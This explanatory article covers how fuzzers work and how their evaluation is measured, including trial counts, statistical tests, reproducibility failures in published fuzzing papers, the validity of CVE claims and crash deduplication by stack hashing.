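# Measuring automated bug finding: fuzzer benchmarks, crash counting and OSS-Fuzz, and their use in testing AI

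## What does a fuzzer do, and what would it mean to measure one?

Fuzzing tests software by running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs, many of them malformed, and watching for failures. The tool that does this is a *fuzzer*, and the software it runs is the *target program*. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) traces the word to 1990, when Barton Miller and others used it for a program that produced streams of random characters for other programs to consume. Miller's group crashed between a quarter and a third of the Unix utilities they tried. Adobe, Cisco, Google and Microsoft now fuzz their own products, hoping to find security flaws before attackers fuzzing the same products do.

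Running a fuzzer is fairly easy, but judging whether one fuzzer is better than another is much harder, and intuition is a poor guide. AFL++, one of the most widely used fuzzers, routinely spliced two saved inputs together when it ran out of new finds. According to AFL++'s *Changelog*, its developers turned splicing off by default because research had found it counterproductive, even though it sounds sensible. They also rewrote the rule for picking the next input after analysing two core-years of data (a core-year is one processor core running for a year). Coverage improved noticeably, though the developers found the results counterintuitive.

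Language models now search for the same kinds of bugs as fuzzers, often in the same open-source programs. The models' developers and evaluators must decide which programs to test on, what counts as one finding and how many attempts are enough. Fuzzing researchers have argued over those decisions since about 2016.

### The fuzzing loop

Take a small image parser as the target program: djpeg, a utility that comes with a common JPEG library and decodes JPEG files. Most modern fuzzers would test it with some version of the loop that Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018) set out in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*:

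1. Choose an input from a queue. At the start the queue holds only the *seed corpus*, the example files that the user supplies.
2. Mutate it. Typical mutations flip bits, add small numbers, or delete and duplicate blocks of data.
3. Run djpeg on the result, recording whether it crashed and which parts of its code it executed.
4. If the input reached code that no earlier input had reached, add it to the queue. If it caused a crash, save it for a human to look at.
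5. Go back to step 1.

The loop depends on speed. AFL++'s *The afl-fuzz approach* recommends more than 500 executions a second, or 43 million a day, and most jobs should run for days or weeks.

Step 4 requires a record of what the program does with each input. When the user compiles djpeg for fuzzing, the compiler inserts a few extra instructions at the branches to record where each execution went. *Code coverage* is the amount of a program's code that a set of inputs executes. Tools count it in different units. AFL, the predecessor of AFL++, counts *edges*, meaning jumps from one straight-line block of code to the next, and keeps a rough tally of how often each jump happened. An input that runs a loop four times can therefore register as new even if an earlier one ran it once.

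Michal Zalewski, who wrote AFL, demonstrated the loop in *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (2014). He gave AFL no information about the JPEG format, and his seed corpus was one text file containing the word "hello". The JPEG decoder he was fuzzing, djpeg, rejected the file at once, as it would reject nearly any random alteration of it. Within about a millisecond AFL had tried setting the first byte to the hexadecimal value ff. djpeg still rejected the file, but took a slightly different path through its code, so AFL kept that file and mutated it further. Soon it set the second byte to d8, which completed the two-byte marker that opens every JPEG, and djpeg's error message changed from "not a JPEG" to a premature end of file. After about six hours on an eight-core machine, the queue contained a valid JPEG, a blank grey image 3 pixels wide and 784 tall.

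The trick is partial credit. LLVM's *libFuzzer*, the manual for another fuzzer, has a toy program that crashes only on the input "HI!" and checks the three characters one after another. Blind guessing at three bytes succeeds about once in 16.8 million tries. With coverage feedback each correct character opens a new branch, and the fuzzer keeps it. In the manual's sample log new coverage turns up at inputs number 144, 157, 1,345 and 1,696, and the crash follows. (libFuzzer also watches the values that the program compares, which helps it here.)

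The loop stalls when a program responds the same way to a nearly correct input as to any other wrong one. Zalewski's example was a file header that must match a fourteen-character password in a single comparison. There are about 5 × 10^33 strings of fourteen bytes, and every wrong one sends the program down the same path. Checksums cause similar trouble, because after nearly any mutation the file's contents no longer match its stored checksum. The usual remedy, a crude one, is to comment out the check before fuzzing.

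### Black box, coverage-guided, symbolic

The JPEG run was *coverage-guided* fuzzing, which many papers call grey-box. It falls between two older approaches. One of them, *black-box* fuzzing, observes only whether the program crashed. It is very fast and needs no special build of the target program. However, as *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026) notes, it has trouble reaching much of the code, because random mutation almost never satisfies a narrow condition.

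*Symbolic execution*, the main white-box technique, treats the input as a set of unknowns, collects the conditions that lead to a given branch, and uses a constraint solver to find an input that satisfies them. Such a tool can find Zalewski's password with little difficulty, because the condition contains the required string. But solvers perform worse as programs grow, according to *Adaptive Grey-Box Fuzz-Testing with Thompson Sampling* (2018), and Manès and colleagues put the computational overhead far above that of black-box fuzzing. Tools that analyze the program less and use less computation often find more bugs. In one 24-hour comparison that Klees and colleagues cite, AFL found 68 bugs and the symbolic executor angr found 16 in the same set of programs. Some tools combine mutation with symbolic execution, using a solver only when mutation stops making progress.

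### Tools, fuzz targets and sanitizers

Four coverage-guided fuzzers recur in this literature: AFL, AFL++, libFuzzer and Honggfuzz. Zalewski released AFL (american fuzzy lop) in November 2013. Google's AFL repository has been read-only since March 2024, and volunteers continue its development in AFL++. libFuzzer is part of the LLVM compiler project. Its original developers have moved to a newer engine, Centipede, and libFuzzer now gets little beyond bug fixes.

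djpeg is a complete program that reads a file, so AFL can run it as it stands. Most code worth fuzzing sits in libraries, which do nothing until some other program calls them. Someone therefore has to write a *fuzz target*, a small function that receives an array of bytes from the fuzzer and passes it to a chosen part of the library. (Many authors say "harness" for the same thing.) For an image library it may be only a few lines that hand the bytes to the decoder and discard the picture. LLVM advises that a fuzz target should accept any input at all, including an empty one, should behave the same way each time, and should be narrow, with one target per file format. The interface has become a shared convention. Honggfuzz's own fuzz target for a JPEG library, of which Pigweed, an embedded-software project, keeps a copy, has the same function name that libFuzzer expects. That is convenient for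 anyone comparing fuzzers, who can give several of them exactly the same job. But a fuzz target also sets a ceiling, since no fuzzer will find a bug in code that the target never calls.

A fuzzer also needs a way to recognise a failure. Manès and colleagues call this the *bug oracle*, and the simplest one checks whether the program crashed. This is a weak test for programs in C and C++, because a program that writes one byte past the end of a buffer may keep running. *Sanitizers* are checks that the compiler builds into the program to catch such errors as they occur. AddressSanitizer, the best known, stops the program when it reads or writes outside the memory it has properly allocated, and reports where this happened. Others look for uninitialised memory or undefined arithmetic.

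Sanitizers add checks that help a fuzzer find bugs that don't crash the program. Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, let anyone on the internet read stray pieces of a server's memory, and reading a little too much memory usually doesn't cause a crash. In *How Heartbleed could've been found* (2015), Hanno Böck rediscovered the flaw with the fuzzer AFL and AddressSanitizer, using a fairly simple setup that relied on no prior knowledge of the bug's details. The checks slow the program down, so the fuzzer tries fewer inputs per hour. They also affect any score, because the same fuzzer trying the same inputs can report more bugs with a sanitizer than without one.

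### Crashing inputs, bugs and vulnerabilities

In September 2023 Google hurriedly patched libwebp, the library that Chrome and much other software use to decode WebP images. *The WebP 0day* (Isosceles, 2023), by Ben Hawkes, reconstructs the flaw. To decompress an image, the library builds a series of lookup tables in a fixed-size block of memory. If an image supplied four valid tables of the largest possible size and then an invalid fifth, the decoder would write past the end of the block before checking whether the fifth table was valid.

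A *crashing input* is a file that makes the program fail. Hawkes found that many files trigger this flaw, some of them writing as far as 400 bytes beyond the block. A *bug* is the underlying mistake in the code. All of these files triggered the same bug, and one patch removed it. A *vulnerability* is a bug that an attacker can use. This bug was certainly a vulnerability, because Google knew of a working exploit in circulation. Hawkes thinks it was probably the same flaw used to put the Pegasus spyware on an iPhone without its owner touching anything.

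So a fuzzer that saved a thousand of these files would have a thousand crashing inputs and one bug. The count would be the same if the files merely made an image viewer quit because of a mistake that is no use to an attacker. Telling the two cases apart can take a lot of debugging. AFL's status screen used to show a tally of "unique crashes", which could be mistaken for a count of bugs. AFL++ later renamed it "saved crashes" to be more precise.

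### When a fuzzer finds nothing

If a fuzzer runs for a week without a crash, the program may have no bugs or the fuzzer may be too weak to find them, and the output looks the same in both cases.

libwebp had been in this position for years. OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software, had been running it, and the coverage reports that Hawkes consulted showed extensive testing of the very image format at fault. Once a crashing file existed, people could go back and ask what had gone wrong. In Mozilla's *Out-of-bounds write in BuildHuffmanTable*, the browser maker's record of the bug, a developer noted that Mozilla's existing fuzzer detected the problem immediately when given the file. The security firm behind SRLabs' *Advanced fuzzing unmasks elusive vulnerabilities* found the same for two of the library's seven fuzz targets. The fuzz targets and the sanitizer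 were fine, then. The search had never produced the right file.

AFL++'s lead developer, writing for SRLabs, then tried to find the bug by fuzzing, with the benefit of hindsight. He instrumented only the functions on the path to the crash and ran many differently configured copies of AFL++ in parallel. After three days, they had not found the bug. The fuzzer would have had to guess about twenty specific bytes, which have roughly 10^48 possible values, with no feedback for getting some of them right. An earlier version of the article had reported success, but the seed corpus turned out to include a partly corrupted file, added by accident. Even with a seed that already contained two thirds of the necessary tables, the fuzzer took about 40 hours to trigger the crash.

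Hawkes contrasts this with an older bug in FreeType, a font library, which heavy fuzzing had also missed. The fuzz targets for FreeType did not use the library the way real programs do, and he believes better ones would have exposed the bug. The two misses called for different remedies, but nobody could tell them apart until the bugs were known. *Ground truth*, meaning independent knowledge of which bugs a program contains and which inputs trigger them, is valuable because it lets a tester count the bugs a fuzzer misses.

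### Comparing fuzzer A with fuzzer B

Suppose a researcher has built fuzzer A and wants to show that it improves on fuzzer B. Klees and colleagues list the choices the researcher must make before running the comparison, each of which can change the result.

The first is the baseline. B should be a strong, current competitor, and its name alone does not identify it, because "AFL" in two papers may be two rather different programs. AFLFast's developers reported that their modified AFL beat the original, but by the time Klees and colleagues ran their own tests, standard AFL had absorbed some of AFLFast's ideas.

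Results also depend on the target programs. A fuzzer that does well on image parsers may be unremarkable on a compiler, and a researcher who picks half a dozen programs by hand can easily favour fuzzer A without meaning to. Ready-made sets exist, including one from the Cyber Grand Challenge, a 2016 contest in which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had automated hacking systems compete.

The performance measure should be the number of bugs found, since users run fuzzers to find bugs. But counting bugs is laborious, whereas the fuzzer outputs crashing inputs and coverage automatically, so researchers often report those instead and hope they track the bug count.

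Seeds can matter as much as the fuzzer. Zalewski's run took six hours to produce a picture that anyone could have supplied at the start. LLVM suggests beginning with a varied collection of small files, both valid and invalid. Google adds that fifty vacation photos are pointless for fuzzing an image library, because they all exercise the same code. If fuzzers A and B start from different files, any difference in their results may be partly due to the files.

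Running time matters because progress is uneven. If Zalewski had stopped his fuzzer after five hours, he would have had no valid images. Soon after the sixth hour he had a wide variety, because the fuzzer was mutating the first one it had produced. A short comparison favors fuzzers that make progress early, and the ranking of two fuzzers can reverse if both run overnight.

Finally, the researcher must choose the number of *trials*, where a trial is one complete run of one fuzzer on one target program. Mutations are random, and the loop magnifies early differences. If an input happens to reach new code in the first minute, it joins the queue and the fuzzer derives further inputs from it. Two trials of the same fuzzer, with the same seeds and program, can therefore produce very different results. Because a single trial of each fuzzer is weak evidence of which is better, the researcher needs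 many trials and a statistical test of whether the gap between A and B is larger than chance would produce.

All this takes a lot of computing time. Testing two fuzzers on ten programs, with twenty 24-hour trials of each fuzzer on each program, takes 9,600 core-hours, or more than a year on a single core. Researchers have an obvious incentive to cut back somewhere, and when Klees and colleagues reviewed 32 published fuzzing papers in 2018, they found none that had handled every item properly.

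## Were published comparisons of fuzzers sound?

Most published comparisons of fuzzers were not sound. Klees and colleagues reviewed 32 papers from 2012 to 2018 that proposed improvements to fuzzing, and found no fully sound evaluation in any of them. They began with ten influential papers from leading security venues, followed citations to and from these, and checked the result with a keyword search. The sample isn't random, but it leans towards well-known work, which makes the finding more striking.

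The 32 research teams handled trials particularly badly. Seventeen never stated how many trials they ran, and Klees and colleagues inferred from context that each ran one. The other 15 ran several, but 12 of them didn't report how much results varied between trials. The remaining three published confidence intervals and left readers to compare them by eye. None of the 32 teams ran a statistical test comparing one fuzzer with another.

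Many of the other choices looked arbitrary. The median number of real programs tested was seven, usually picked by hand and with no argument that they were representative. Four teams tested binutils, a set of GNU tools for handling compiled programs, but they used three different versions. Running times ranged from an hour to several weeks, generally with no reason given. Ten teams said only that their seed corpus wasn't empty, and nine more said only that their seeds were valid files. About a quarter of the teams counted bugs directly.

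None of this proves that a given result was wrong. A single trial of each fuzzer may still favour the better one, and seven hand-picked programs may still be representative. So Klees and colleagues tested how easily one well-known result would change.

### AFL against AFLFast

Klees and colleagues tested AFLFast's reported advantage over standard AFL by running both fuzzers on five programs. AFLFast, released in 2016, spends more time on inputs that follow rarely used paths through a program. Three of the programs (nm, objdump and cxxfilt) are part of binutils and came from the AFLFast evaluation. The video tool FFmpeg and the image converter gif2png came from evaluations of other fuzzers. A typical configuration had 30 trials of 24 hours each, and the whole project used over 50,000 CPU hours, or nearly six years on one core.

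The table gives median crashes per trial for some of these configurations. It includes only crashes that AFL classes as "unique", and their number is a poor guide to the number of bugs. The "unique" crashes from cxxfilt, about 57,000 of them, were reduced to nine bugs and a few leftovers.

| Program and seeds | Hours | AFL | AFLFast | Statistically significant? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nm, empty file | 24 | 448 | 1,239 | Yes |
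| nm, one valid file | 24 | 23 | 24 | No |
| nm, three sampled files | 6 | 0 | 4 | Yes |
| nm, three sampled files | 24 | 14 | 8 | Yes |
| gif2png, empty file | 24 | 39 | 51 | No |
| FFmpeg, empty file | 24 | 382.5 | 369.5 | No |

The first row matches what AFLFast's developers had reported, and a gap that size is extremely unlikely to be due to chance. But in the individual trials, one AFL run found just over 1,200 crashes and one AFLFast run found about 800. A researcher who ran each fuzzer once and happened to get those two runs would have concluded that AFL was better.

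Changing the seed removed the advantage altogether. When the fuzzers started from the valid file in the second row, a compiled "hello world" program and a very ordinary input for nm, both found far fewer crashes and performed about equally. Reporting only that the seeds were valid isn't enough either. On FFmpeg, a video that the team generated led each fuzzer to around 100 crashes, while a sample video from FFmpeg's website led to fewer than five.

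Klees and colleagues got a stranger result when they ran AFL with coverage tracking switched off, which makes it a black-box fuzzer. On FFmpeg, it found no crashes starting from the empty file and 5,000 starting from the generated video, compared with 102 for normal AFL. The 5,000 is suspiciously round. The two figures also may not be comparable, because AFL normally removes duplicate crashes by comparing coverage, which it can't do with tracking off.

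The third and fourth rows come from the same trials at different times. At six hours, no AFL trial had found a crash in nm, and AFLFast's lead was highly significant. By 24 hours, AFL had a significant lead. Running more six-hour trials would not have revealed this reversal, because AFLFast's early lead was real. Progress can also be sudden: on gif2png, AFL's median crash count was still zero after 13 hours but about 40 after 20 hours.

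With the empty seed, AFLFast beat AFL on all three binutils programs, but not on FFmpeg or gif2png. The binutils programs were the only ones in which AFLFast's developers had found crashes. Their published result therefore held up under roughly their own conditions, but it was much weaker as evidence that AFLFast is generally the better fuzzer.

Klees and colleagues ended with five recommendations:

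- Run multiple trials and compare the fuzzers with a statistical test.
- Use a range of target programs with known bugs.
- Measure performance by known bugs found, and treat code coverage as a secondary measure.
- Try several seed corpora, including an empty file, and document them.
- Run each trial for at least 24 hours, or justify a shorter time, and plot performance over time.

### What the statistical test does

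In the conference talk *Fuzzing and how to evaluate it* (Hicks, 2020), Michael Hicks, a co-author of the 2018 paper, uses two dice to show why averages are not enough. One die lands on 6, 6, 1, 1, 6 and the other lands on 4 five times. The first has the higher median, but the means are equal, so which die is better depends on the choice of average. After only five rolls, neither average is very certain.

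Klees and colleagues used the *Mann-Whitney U test*, which is based on the order of the results. Suppose that in five trials each, fuzzer A finds 9, 7, 6, 5 and 4 bugs, and fuzzer B finds 8, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Comparing every trial of A with every trial of B gives 25 pairings. A's best trial beats all five of B's, and each of A's other four trials beats four of B's and loses to the one that found 8. The statistic U is the number of pairings A wins, which is 21.

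Dividing 21 by the 25 pairings gives the *A12 effect size*, 0.84. It estimates the probability that a randomly chosen trial of A beats a randomly chosen trial of B, with a tie counting as half a win. A value of 0.5 means neither fuzzer tends to win.

The p-value is calculated by assuming that the fuzzers are equally good, so that every way of dividing the ten results between A and B is equally likely. There are 252 ways to split ten results into two groups of five. A wins 21 or more pairings in 12 of them, and B does in another 12. The exact two-sided p-value is therefore 24/252, or about 0.095, which is above the conventional threshold of 0.05. An effect of 0.84 would be large if real, but five trials per fuzzer are too few to rule out luck here.

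The p-value is how often two equally good fuzzers would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. Hicks's slides incorrectly define it as the probability that the conclusion is wrong.

Comparing results only by their order avoids the t-test's assumption of a normal distribution, which fuzzing results often don't follow. But it treats 9 bugs against 8 the same as 9 against 0. A12 measures how reliably A wins, so a user who wants to know how many extra bugs A will find still has to look at the counts.

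### Checking the advice on bugs

Klees and colleagues pointed out a gap in their 2018 experiments. They had shown that crash counts vary with the seeds, running time and chance, but bug counts might vary much less if most of a program's crashes come from the same few bugs.

In *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021), Paaßen, Surminski and colleagues tested this by counting bugs. They compared eight configurations of AFL and its descendants on 42 programs from the Cyber Grand Challenge, each with one known bug. They confirmed every find by checking that the crashing input did not crash the patched version. The experiments took 284,000 CPU hours, about 32 years on one core.

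The rankings still changed with the number of trials. After ten trials, AFL and another variant, FairFuzz, clearly outperformed AFLFast, but after 30 the three were level. Runs shorter than eight hours risked a false conclusion on these programs. The rankings also depended on which programs were tested. When Paaßen and colleagues drew random subsets of 15 programs from a set of 42, some subsets put a different fuzzer first, and even subsets of 35 could change the order. Real sample inputs usually helped as seeds, but AFL missed five bugs with them that it found when it started from an empty file.

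The fuzzers in this experiment were closely related, which probably made the rankings more fragile than they would be for tools of different designs. But such comparisons are common, since much fuzzing research compares a modified AFL with AFL itself. The programs were also small, averaging under 2,000 lines in the original collection. Paaßen and colleagues advise researchers short of computing power to shorten their trials before running fewer of them.

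### Did practice improve?

Some evaluation practices improved quickly. Hicks looked at 15 papers from 2018 to 2020, without claiming to be comprehensive, and found that 14 teams had run multiple trials, typically five. Thirteen had run their fuzzers for at least 24 hours, and seven had used a statistical test, up from none. Reporting of seeds had not changed.

In a larger check, *SoK: Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing*, Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024) identified 289 fuzzing papers from seven leading security and software engineering conferences between 2018 and 2023, and closely read a random 150. The usual running time had become 24 hours, which 56% of the teams used in at least one experiment. Only 21 of the 150 teams did not state how many trials they ran, a much smaller share than in 2018.

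The statistics were still poor. Of the 150 papers, 94 (63%) included no statistical test, 83 had at least one experiment with fewer than ten trials, and 109 gave no measure of uncertainty, such as a standard deviation or an interval on a plot. Only 15 reported A12. Half of the papers did not disclose their seeds. The papers used 753 different target programs, 76% of which appeared in only one paper, which makes it hard to compare results across papers.

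Even a team that runs the Mann-Whitney test may use too few trials to get a significant result. Schloegel and colleagues give the example of two fuzzers with three trials each, one covering 1,000, 1,001 and 1,002 units of code and the other 1,205, 1,207 and 1,208. The gap is obvious, but six results can be split into two groups of three in only 20 ways. Two of these separate the groups completely, so the p-value can never fall below 0.10, and the usual threshold for significance is 0.05. With four trials each, the result is significant only if one fuzzer beats the other in every pairing. Twenty-two of the 150 teams ran the test on five or fewer trials.

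Schloegel and colleagues now recommend at least ten trials, and prefer permutation or bootstrap tests, which reshuffle or resample the measured results. Changing the test doesn't help if each fuzzer has only three trials, because an exact permutation test still has only 20 possible arrangements of the results. They also warn about comparing many fuzzers in pairs. Eleven fuzzers make 55 pairs, and if all eleven were equally good, a 5% threshold would still produce two or three "significant" differences on average. They recommend first testing whether there is any difference in the whole group, and only then looking for the pairs responsible.

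### Eight attempts at reproduction

Schloegel and colleagues then tried to reproduce parts of the results from eight papers, and could not fully reproduce the claims in any of them. They had picked papers that caught their attention during the review, so we can't use this result to estimate how much of the literature would fail to reproduce. It is better evidence of how comparisons go wrong, and the causes were quite varied.

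Some comparisons were flawed because of the baseline they used. The developers of FuzzJIT, a fuzzer for the compilers inside JavaScript engines, had reported 16% to 33% more coverage than Fuzzilli, an established rival. Schloegel and colleagues measured 2% to 12% less coverage than Fuzzilli. They suspect that the original comparison used an outdated version of Fuzzilli, but FuzzJIT's developers did not reply to them. FuzzJIT had already passed an artifact evaluation, in which reviewers check that the published code is available and works, but passing is not evidence that the results hold.

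DARWIN, which uses an evolutionary algorithm to choose its mutations, won a distinguished paper award in 2023. Its developers reported the highest median coverage on 15 of 19 programs, but in the new runs it led on 4 of 18. Schloegel and colleagues then replaced the evolutionary algorithm with random choice and found no significant difference. I would expect a careful reader to ask for this comparison first, because beating AFL doesn't show which part of a new fuzzer caused the improvement.

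Other gaps came from the measurements. FishFuzz's developers had measured every fuzzer's coverage on a build of the program that favoured FishFuzz. On cxxfilt, FishFuzz's lead over AFL++ was 8.44% by that method and 1.69% on a standard build. The published files for PolyFuzz included 58 seeds for one image library, but only 39 for the competing fuzzer. PolyFuzz's seeds covered 814 edges before any fuzzing began, and the competitor's covered 218. PolyFuzz's developers replied that they had given all the fuzzers the same seeds in the original evaluation, but they had not kept the files needed to check this.

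MemLock, a fuzzer that looks for inputs that exhaust a program's memory, shows how crash counts can mislead. It produced significantly more "unique" crashes than AFL, but when Schloegel and colleagues traced the crashes in three programs to their causes, they attributed four bugs to AFL and three to MemLock. For one program, MemLock's developers had also lowered the limit on stack memory, which makes memory-exhaustion crashes easier to trigger, without saying so in their paper. With the normal limit, the reported crashes did not appear.

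### CVE counts as evidence

Many researchers avoid these difficulties by pointing to new bugs in real software, usually with a list of CVEs (numbered entries in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities) as evidence. Of the 150 teams, 59 claimed at least one CVE, and together they claimed 662. Schloegel and colleagues randomly chose 35 of these 59 teams' papers and checked all 339 CVEs claimed in them.

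Maintainers had acknowledged 145 of the 339 CVEs, or 43%, and had fixed all but two of those. Another 37 were invalid, for example because they were duplicates or because the maintainers did not consider the behaviour a bug. Maintainers had ignored 69. The remaining 88 were still marked "reserved", so outsiders could not see the details needed to assess them. The 43% is therefore a lower bound. Of the 251 CVEs that Schloegel and colleagues could inspect, maintainers had acknowledged 58%.

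That is still a low figure for what researchers present as proof of practical value. Some of the ignored reports concerned projects that their owners had abandoned years earlier or that hardly anyone used. Six of MemLock's CVEs described the same bug in a small JavaScript engine, whose maintainers never acknowledged it. The paper on SoFi, a JavaScript fuzzer, listed seven vulnerabilities in major browser engines. The browser developers rejected all seven as not being bugs, six of them before the paper's submission deadline.

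A list of CVEs would be weak evidence that one fuzzer is better than another, even if every CVE were valid. The number found depends on which programs the researchers chose, how long they ran the fuzzer and whether anyone had fuzzed those programs before. Without a baseline, readers also can't tell whether AFL would have found the same bugs in the same time. Schloegel and colleagues suggest checking this by running other current fuzzers on the same programs. They would also leave CVE requests to maintainers, and they don't think a paper should need any CVEs.

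### Why identical runs diverge

An obvious remedy for luck is to make a fuzzer repeat the same random choices in every run. Those choices come from a pseudo-random number generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number. That number is also called a seed, but it is unrelated to the seed corpus. AFL++ and libFuzzer both let the user fix this number.

In *The unbearable randomness of fuzzing*, a study from the French research institute EURECOM, Zhang, Malmain and colleagues (2026) separated the sources of variation by removing them one at a time. They first ran the fuzzer AFL++ on an empty fuzz target, so that no program code ran and only the machine could cause differences. Over 100 runs of 23 hours each on their own server, the number of executions had a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean) of 1.8%. On Google's cloud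 it was 3.6%. Processor temperature, memory caches and the operating system's scheduling all contribute to such noise.

The variation was often far larger with real programs, even though Zhang and colleagues had fixed the random seed and made AFL++ take its inputs in queue order. On a font converter, runs with identical settings executed from 138 million to 591 million inputs. Across 20 programs, they found no significant difference in variability between this setup and ordinary random fuzzing.

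The fuzzing loop amplifies the noise. AFL and its descendants spend more effort on inputs that run quickly, so a tiny delay can change how much effort an input gets, and two runs then mutate different files. The target program can also behave slightly differently between runs. Zhang and colleagues traced one such case in Bloaty, a tool that analyses the size of compiled programs, even though AFL++ had rated Bloaty 100% stable. A system call occasionally failed, which slightly changed the program's internal path but not its visible behaviour. As a result, AFL++ kept an input in the runs where it detected new coverage and discarded it in the others, and the runs diverged within seconds.

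Fuzzer comparisons would need several trials even if each run could be repeated exactly. A run is only one sample of what the fuzzer might do, and repeating a lucky one exactly would reproduce the same lucky result.

Zhang and colleagues re-examined nine experiments from spring 2021 on FuzzBench, Google's fuzzer-testing service. Each had used the same versions of 11 fuzzers on the same 22 programs, with about 20 trials apiece. Coverage varied by under 10% in most cases, much less than the number of executions did. Yet the ranking of fuzzers stayed the same in all nine experiments on only one of the 22 programs. In one case, a fuzzer that came second on one day came ninth on another.

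Rankings exaggerate the problem somewhat. Zhang and colleagues mention that on curl, a file-transfer tool, Honggfuzz beat AFL++ on 25 May and lost to it on 29 May. But the two fuzzers' mean coverage in their data was nearly identical, at 17,965 and 17,960, so the reversal matters only to readers who care which fuzzer ranks first regardless of the margin.

### How many trials are enough?

The *power* of an experiment is the probability that it will detect a difference of a given size if that difference exists. A non-significant result from a low-power experiment is only weak evidence that there is no difference, because the experiment would probably have missed a real one.

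Zhang and colleagues use a standard approximation for the Mann-Whitney test. For a 5% false-alarm rate and 95% power, the number of trials that each fuzzer needs is

n ≈ 1.80 / (Φ(P / (√2 × CV)) − 0.5)²

Here P is the percentage by which A improves on B, CV is the coefficient of variation, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The Φ term is the probability that a trial of A beats a trial of B when both follow normal distributions with the same spread, so it is A12 under another name. In the earlier example A12 was 0.84. If that were the true value, each fuzzer would need about 16 trials, not five. (The constant is for a one-sided test, and a two-sided test needs about a fifth more.)

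The formula also implies that 20 trials can reliably detect an A12 of 0.8 or more, which corresponds to an improvement of about 1.2 times the coefficient of variation. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, on the cloud, the smallest detectable improvement in the number of executions is 4.25% for the empty fuzz target and 53% for a colour-management library.

Small improvements take many trials to confirm. DARWIN's developers reported an average coverage gain of 1.73% over AFL. On a program where coverage varies by 5% between trials, detecting a gain that small takes about 190 trials of each fuzzer, according to the formula. So although Schloegel and colleagues found no significant difference between DARWIN and its random version in their reproduction attempt, they could not rule out a small one.

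By this formula, 20 trials were enough to compare coverage for about 55% of the fuzzer pairs in the 2021 data. The nine experiments together supplied over 100 trials for each fuzzer and program, which was enough for another 30% of pairs but too few for the remaining 15%. Every program had at least one pair of AFL relatives that 20 trials could not distinguish.

Some of those pairs may perform equally well. The required number of trials grows without limit as the difference shrinks, so a requirement of several thousand usually means that it hardly matters which of the two fuzzers is used on that program. Zhang and colleagues suggest a small pilot experiment to find the programs that best distinguish fuzzers, followed by a large experiment on those programs. They don't propose running thousands of trials.

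Using a pilot to choose programs that separate the fuzzers can exaggerate the difference between them. The binutils programs showed a very clear difference between AFLFast and AFL, while FFmpeg and gif2png did not. A pilot would have favoured binutils, and the full experiment would then have made AFLFast look better than it generally was. A researcher who selects programs this way should report the ones that the pilot eliminated, because ties are also evidence of how the fuzzers compare.

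### The objection from cost

Zhang and colleagues calculate that comparing five fuzzers on 23 programs, with 20 trials of 24 hours each, takes 55,200 CPU hours, or more than six CPU-years. With 30 trials, it would take more than nine CPU-years. Researchers usually have to repeat at least part of the comparison whenever they change the fuzzer. The computation required puts small university groups at a disadvantage to Google. FuzzBench eased the problem by running experiments for free, but by 2025 Zhang and colleagues could no longer get coverage reports from it.

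Some recent evidence supports using fewer trials. In *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation* (2026), cutting the number from 20 to five barely changed the benchmark scores or the conclusions about which fuzzers did better. The scores came from a statistical model of the fuzzing process, so the finding may not carry over to ordinary bug counts. It is also compatible with the power analysis, whose formula gave seven trials, the lowest number it can sensibly produce, for most pairs of fuzzers on the image library libpng. A few trials will often reveal a large difference between fuzzers, but small differences need more. *Building Sound Evaluation Practices for Rust-Based Security Frameworks* (2026) still uses 30 trials of 24 hours as a reasonable and feasible standard.

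With a fixed amount of computing time, researchers can run more trials only by making each one shorter. Cutting trials from 24 hours to eight would allow three times as many, and Paaßen and colleagues' results suggest that this is often worthwhile. Zhang and colleagues also report that runs differ less from one another early on. But on nm, the leading fuzzer changed at some point between six and 24 hours, so researchers running only six-hour trials would have missed the change, however many they ran.

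The 55,200-hour experiment would take 24 days on one 96-core server, the size of machine Zhang and colleagues used locally, so it is more practical than a total in "CPU-years" suggests. That is still a burden for a group that has to do it repeatedly, and it can justify running ten trials where 30 would be better, but not leaving out the number of trials, the version of the baseline or the seed files, which take almost no effort to report.

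## When are two crashes the same bug?

The number of bugs a fuzzer has found depends on what counts as one bug, which Klees and colleagues concede is a subjective question with no easy answer. Their working definition is that two crashing inputs show the same bug if one minimal fix stops both, as a single patch did for the many files that triggered the libwebp flaw.

The definition only works with the word "minimal". *Semantic Crash Bucketing* (van Tonder, Kotheimer and Le Goues, 2018) points out that otherwise a line making the program exit as soon as it starts would stop every crash, so all the program's bugs would count as one. The definition also fails to cover an input that overflows two buffers in succession. Fixing either overflow leaves the other to crash the program, so the input belongs to neither bug. The paper leaves this case to later research because inputs from fuzzers typically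 trigger only one bug.

The bigger difficulty is that no fix exists yet when the fuzzer saves a crash. People therefore use *crash deduplication*, which groups crashing inputs by how the program behaved, and hope that the groups correspond to bugs.

### Coverage profiles and stack hashes

AFL uses the coverage it has already recorded to decide whether a crash is "unique". A crash is unique if the program executed an edge that no earlier crash had executed, or skipped an edge that every earlier crash had executed. This rule is plausible because different bugs usually lie on different paths, but it can count one bug several times if several paths lead to it. Klees and colleagues imagine a program that takes one branch if its input begins with "a" and another if it doesn't, and then calls a function that always crashes. AFL would count this single bug twice. A real parser has many branches unrelated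 to a given bug, and each can add to the count.

A *stack hash* identifies a crash by its function calls rather than its branches. A running program keeps a call stack, which is a list of the functions that have started but not finished. Each entry is called a frame. After a crash, the tool takes the most recent frames, often three to five, and reduces them to a short fingerprint. It then groups crashes that have the same fingerprint.

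Whether two crashes count as the same bug depends on the number of stack frames compared. In an example from Klees and colleagues, the functions `f` and `g` both call `format`, which has a bug that corrupts a string. Then `format` passes the string to `prepare`, which passes it to `output`, where the program crashes. A fuzzer finds one crash through `f` and another through `g`.

| Frames hashed | Crash through f | Crash through g | Result |
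| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | output, prepare | output, prepare | One group, which other bugs can join |
| 3 | output, prepare, format | output, prepare, format | One group, correctly |
| 5 | output, prepare, format, f, f's caller | output, prepare, format, g, g's caller | Two groups for one bug |

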